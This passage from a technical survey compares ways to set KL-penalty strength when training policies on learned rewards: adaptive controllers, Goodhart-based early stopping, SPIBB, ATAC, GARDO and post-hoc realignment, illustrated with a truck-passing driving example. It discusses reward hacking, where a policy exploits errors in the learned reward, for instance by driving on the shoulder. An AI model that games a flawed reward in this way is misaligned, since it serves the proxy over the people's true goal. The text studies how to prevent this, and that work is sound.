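Policies trained with a coefficient of σ/2, which the formula gives for r = 0.87, clearly beat the reference policy on three tasks and did slightly worse than it on the fourth. This is encouraging for a designer who can't tune on the true reward, though we can single out σ/2 only because we have seen the results. The best coefficients were smaller, and the formula gives them only for correlations of 0.98 or more. All four tasks also used online training and hand-written rewards known to correlate positively with the true reward, whereas a designer who infers a reward from a log has to assume that the correlation is positive.

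### Aiming for a fixed distance

A designer can also choose a distance from the reference policy and let training find the β that produces it. Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues (2019), in *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences*, did this because runs with the same β but different random seeds sometimes ended at quite different KL divergences, which made them hard to compare. Their controller measures the current KL divergence and updates β in two steps:

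e = (KL − target) / target, limited to between −0.2 and 0.2

new β = β · (1 + 0.1·e)

β rises when the policy is too far away and falls when it is too close. Each update changes β by at most 2%, so correcting a starting value ten times too small takes at least 116 updates.

The controller corrects for the scale of the learned reward. If someone multiplies the reward by ten, β also ends up ten times as large and the final policy stays the same. The controller can also run offline, because a designer can calculate the KL divergence between action probabilities at recorded states without any trials.

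But the designer now has to choose the target. In the truck example, a target of 0.043 leads to the policy at β = 1, which earns 0.679, and a target of 0.428 leads to the policy at β = 0.5, which earns 0.521. The log provides no basis for choosing between them. A target from another task may be meaningless. Ziegler and colleagues used a target of 8 in one experiment with short passages of text. In the truck example, the KL divergence can't exceed 6.9, its value when the policy always uses the shoulder, so with a target of 8 the controller would keep lowering β until the policy always used the shoulder.

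A target also forces the policy to move when there is no good reason to. Suppose the learned reward barely distinguishes between the actions, with differences a hundredth of their usual size. At a fixed β of 1, the policy would stay almost identical to the clone. The controller would lower β to 0.01 and produce the same departures as before, on much weaker evidence. A designer could avoid this by setting a minimum β, but that again requires choosing a strength.

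The controller can also react too late. In an experiment in *Fine-Tuning Language Models with Advantage-Induced Policy Alignment* (2023), the reward under such a controller rose at first, then began to drop partway through training. According to the paper, it dropped because the policy had moved so far from the original model that the KL term outweighed the reward.

Ziegler and colleagues could judge the results because people compared the trained models' outputs. For a policy trained from a driving log, someone would similarly have to judge the driving.

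### Stopping before the reward misleads

Karwowski, Bai and colleagues (2023), in *Goodhart's Law in Reinforcement Learning*, derive a rule for when to stop training. They treat a reward function as a vector with one component for each state-action pair. A policy's occupancy measure is a point in the same space, and the policy's return rises as the point moves in the reward's direction. They remove the parts of each reward that affect all policies equally, then measure the difference between the learned and true rewards as the angle θ between them. An angle of zero means the two rewards rank all policies in the same order.

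Suppose the designer knows only that θ is at most 30°. A training step that moves the policy at 50° to the learned reward is at most 80° from the true one, so the true return rises. A step at 70° could be 100° from the true reward, and the true return could fall. The limit is 90° − θ, or 60° here. The designer can't observe the angle to the true reward, but can calculate the angle to the learned one from how much learned return each step gains. The rule is to stop as soon as

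(gain in learned return) / (distance moved in occupancy) < sin θ · (length of the learned reward)

For θ = 30°, training stops when a step gains less than half the learned return that a step of the same length in the direction of the reward would gain.

This rule is nearly the same as the correlation formula. The correlation r is the cosine of an angle between the two rewards, so √(1 − r²) is the sine of that angle, and σ_learned is the length of the learned reward. But Laidlaw and colleagues weight each state-action pair by how often the reference policy visits it, while Karwowski and colleagues weight all pairs equally. In the truck example, the angle is 38° with the visit weights and 160° with equal weights, because equal weights make the shoulder count as much as staying in the lane. If θ can be more than 90°, no change to the policy is certain to help, so a designer who knew the unweighted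 angle would keep the clone.

Karwowski and colleagues tested the rule in small simulated environments, such as grids and randomly generated tasks, where they could set both rewards. The true return eventually fell in 19.3% of the experiments without early stopping and in none with it. But stopping early lost 10% to 44% of the reward on average, depending on the type and size of the environment. The loss was smaller when θ was small.

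These experiments used the correct θ. Training stops earlier than necessary if the designer's θ is too large, and the policy may do as much harm as one trained without the rule if θ is too small. Karwowski and colleagues suggest estimating θ from the reward-learning method and the amount of data, or from expert judgments of the true reward. The first option is doubtful for demonstrations, because more recordings of timid drivers don't bring the inferred reward closer to the true one. Their experiments also started from a random policy, but the underlying theorem compares any two policies, so training could start from the clone.

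### Promises not to do worse than the demonstrator

Some offline algorithms come with a guarantee that the trained policy will perform about as well as the policy that collected the data, or better. If the guarantee holds at every strength, the worst result of choosing the wrong strength is missing an improvement.

Laroche, Trichelair and Tachet des Combes (2017), in *Safe Policy Improvement with Baseline Bootstrapping*, propose one such method, SPIBB. It counts how often each action appears in each state in the data. If the count is below a threshold N, the trained policy must take that action as often as the reference policy does. The trained policy gives all the remaining probability to the action estimated to be best among those that appear at least N times.

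The guarantee, with probability at least 1 − δ, is

real gain ≥ estimated gain − (4·V_max/(1 − γ)) · √( (2/N) · log( 2·S·A·2^S / δ ) )

where S and A are the numbers of states and actions and V_max is the largest possible return. A higher N makes the last term smaller but leaves the policy less freedom. The bound is far too loose to use directly. *More for Less* (2023) rearranges it to give the N needed for a given loss. For 25 states, 4 actions, rewards between −1 and 1, γ = 0.95 and 95% confidence, keeping the last term to a tenth of the range of possible returns takes about 8 million recordings of each well-recorded pair. Laroche and colleagues therefore treat N as a setting to tune. In tests that repeated data collection and training 100,000 times, they found that SPIBB was both safer and better on average than existing methods. Those tests used correct rewards.

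If the learned reward is wrong, the formula guarantees only the return measured by that reward, but the limit on rarely recorded actions still holds because it depends only on counts. With 1,000 recorded decisions behind the truck and N = 50, SPIBB keeps the probability of taking the shoulder at 0.1%, even though the learned reward for the shoulder is far too high. It overtakes the rest of the time and earns a true reward of 0.997.

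This protection disappears as the log grows. A million decisions would include about 1,000 uses of the shoulder, well above the threshold, so SPIBB would treat the shoulder as a well-understood action and always use it. The count measures how well an action's consequences can be estimated from the data, not whether the reward scores them correctly. The count also doesn't help with common actions. SPIBB trained on the timid drivers' reward would almost always stay behind the truck and earn 0.498, less than the drivers' own 0.647.

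ATAC, the pessimistic algorithm that Li, Misra and colleagues trained on meaningless rewards, makes its promise without counting. Ching-An Cheng and colleagues introduced it in *Adversarially Trained Actor Critic for Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2022). Its critic f looks for the least favorable comparison between the policy and the demonstrator that still roughly fits the data. For each policy, the critic minimizes

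(average of f for the policy's actions − average of f for the recorded actions) + w · (f's error as a Q-function)

and the policy then maximizes the first part. A larger w ties the critic more closely to the reward and makes it less pessimistic, so increasing w has the opposite effect to increasing β.

The guarantee follows in three steps, ignoring sampling error:

1. A policy that copies the demonstrator scores zero against every critic, so the best policy scores at least zero against its own critic.
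2. The policy's correct Q-function is one of the options open to the critic, and its error is zero. The critic's score for the policy is therefore no higher than the score under the correct Q-function.
3. Under the correct Q-function, the first part equals the policy's gain in return over the demonstrator, multiplied by 1 − γ. That gain can't be negative.

The argument doesn't depend on the weight w, so the guarantee holds at any strength. But "the correct Q-function" here means the one for the reward in the data. If that reward is learned, ATAC guarantees only that the learned return won't fall, and a policy that drives on the shoulder easily meets that condition.

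For a single decision with a fully flexible critic, solving the critic's problem exactly gives a chi-squared penalty of strength 1/(2w). In the truck example, the true reward is highest at w ≈ 6.6 and falls below the drivers' once w exceeds about 57. The guarantee about the learned reward holds both below and above that value. At w = 0 the learned reward has no influence and ATAC only imitates, so a designer who doubts the learned reward still has to decide how far above zero to set w.

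### Penalizing only the suspicious cases

A designer who knew where the learned reward was wrong could apply the penalty there and nowhere else. He and colleagues try to approximate this in GARDO, their method for training image generators online. It applies the KL penalty to only about 10% of the images in each batch, selecting the ones with the highest value of

(share of the batch the image beats on the learned reward) − (average share it beats on two other reward models)

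If an image beats 95% of the batch on the learned reward but only 30% and 40% on the other two reward models, its value is 0.60, and training probably penalizes it. An image that does equally well on all three has a value of zero. Comparing ranks works even when the reward models use different scales. Training never optimizes for higher scores on the other two models, so it doesn't directly push the generator to exploit their errors.

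He and colleagues report that penalizing only this small share of images was enough to prevent reward hacking, and that training was faster than when every image was penalized. GARDO also periodically replaces the reference with a recent version of the trained model. Like the resets that Ackermann and colleagues studied, this removes any fixed limit on how far the trained model can move from the original.

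The two other reward models, which predict what people like in images, provide the missing judgment. For a driving policy, a designer could use an independent check for collisions or illegal lane use. Reward networks trained on the same log would be a poor substitute. If they had all learned to favor the same timid driving, the method would detect no problem and would remove the penalty that limits how timid the policy can become.

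Several offline methods from earlier sections, such as Mao and colleagues' ANQ, also vary the constraint, but they use the learned values to decide where to tighten or loosen it.

Some designers trust the reward enough to remove the penalty everywhere. Ackermann and colleagues point out that recent language-model projects, including GLM-4.5 and Olmo, have done this for tasks where a fixed rule checks the answer. In those tasks, whoever wrote the rule judged that it was hard to fool, but a reward inferred from logged demonstrations offers no comparable assurance.

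### Choosing the strength after training

The designer can also postpone the choice. Tianlin Liu and colleagues (2024), in *Decoding-time Realignment of Language Models*, show how to get policies at other strengths from a single trained one. *KL Penalty Control via Perturbation for Direct Preference Optimization* (2025) restates the result. If π_β is the best policy at strength β, then the best policy at strength β/λ is

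π_(β/λ) ∝ π_ref · ( π_β / π_ref )^λ

This follows from the exponential formula for the best KL-penalized policy, in which π_β/π_ref is proportional to exp(r/β). In the truck example, setting λ to 2 turns the policy trained at β = 1 into the one for β = 0.5, and setting λ to ½ turns it into the one for β = 2. The calculation requires neither the learned reward nor further training.

Errors in the trained policy grow in the same way. If the network at β = 1 gives the shoulder twice the probability it should, then at λ = 4 the odds of using the shoulder are 16 times too high. Training at a weak penalty and strengthening it afterwards is safer, because a λ below 1 shrinks such errors.

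When decisions come in sequence, applying the formula at each step is only an approximation, because an action's value also depends on how the policy will behave later. In the earlier choice between following the truck and taking an exit with a reward of 2, a policy trained with a value penalty at β = 0.25 takes the exit by odds of 16 to 1. Training it at β = 1 instead and applying the formula with λ = 4 gives odds of about 190 to 1. The approximation favors the safer choice here, but it isn't guaranteed to do so in other cases.

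*KL Penalty Control via Perturbation for Direct Preference Optimization* uses the formula during training. For each recorded pair of answers, it estimates how the policy would treat the pair at a slightly larger and a slightly smaller β, then chooses one of these values or keeps the current one. The average of the chosen values becomes the next β. The method trains on a fixed dataset, but it needs people's judgments about which answer is better, and demonstrations don't include those.

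Swazinna, Udluft and Runkler (2022), in *User-Interactive Offline Reinforcement Learning*, train a single policy that takes the strength as an extra input. Training covers the whole range of strengths, so the policy learns how to act at each one without relying on the reweighting formula. The user can start close to the demonstrator's behavior, loosen the constraint gradually, and go back if performance gets worse.

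In this approach, the operator judges by watching the real system, which can correct errors that no calculation from the log would reveal. With the timid drivers' reward, for example, the operator would see the car become more hesitant as the constraint loosened, and could return to the drivers' own behavior.

However, the operator has to use a bad setting to find out that it is bad. Suppose someone watches 50 decisions behind the truck at each strength. The chance of seeing the car use the shoulder at least once is 40% at β = 1 and 99% at β = 0.5. At β = 0.5 the operator would almost certainly notice the problem, but only after the car had driven on the shoulder. This may be acceptable in an industrial process that can tolerate a few minutes of poor control. On a public road, the operator would need a simulator accurate enough to show the same mistake first.
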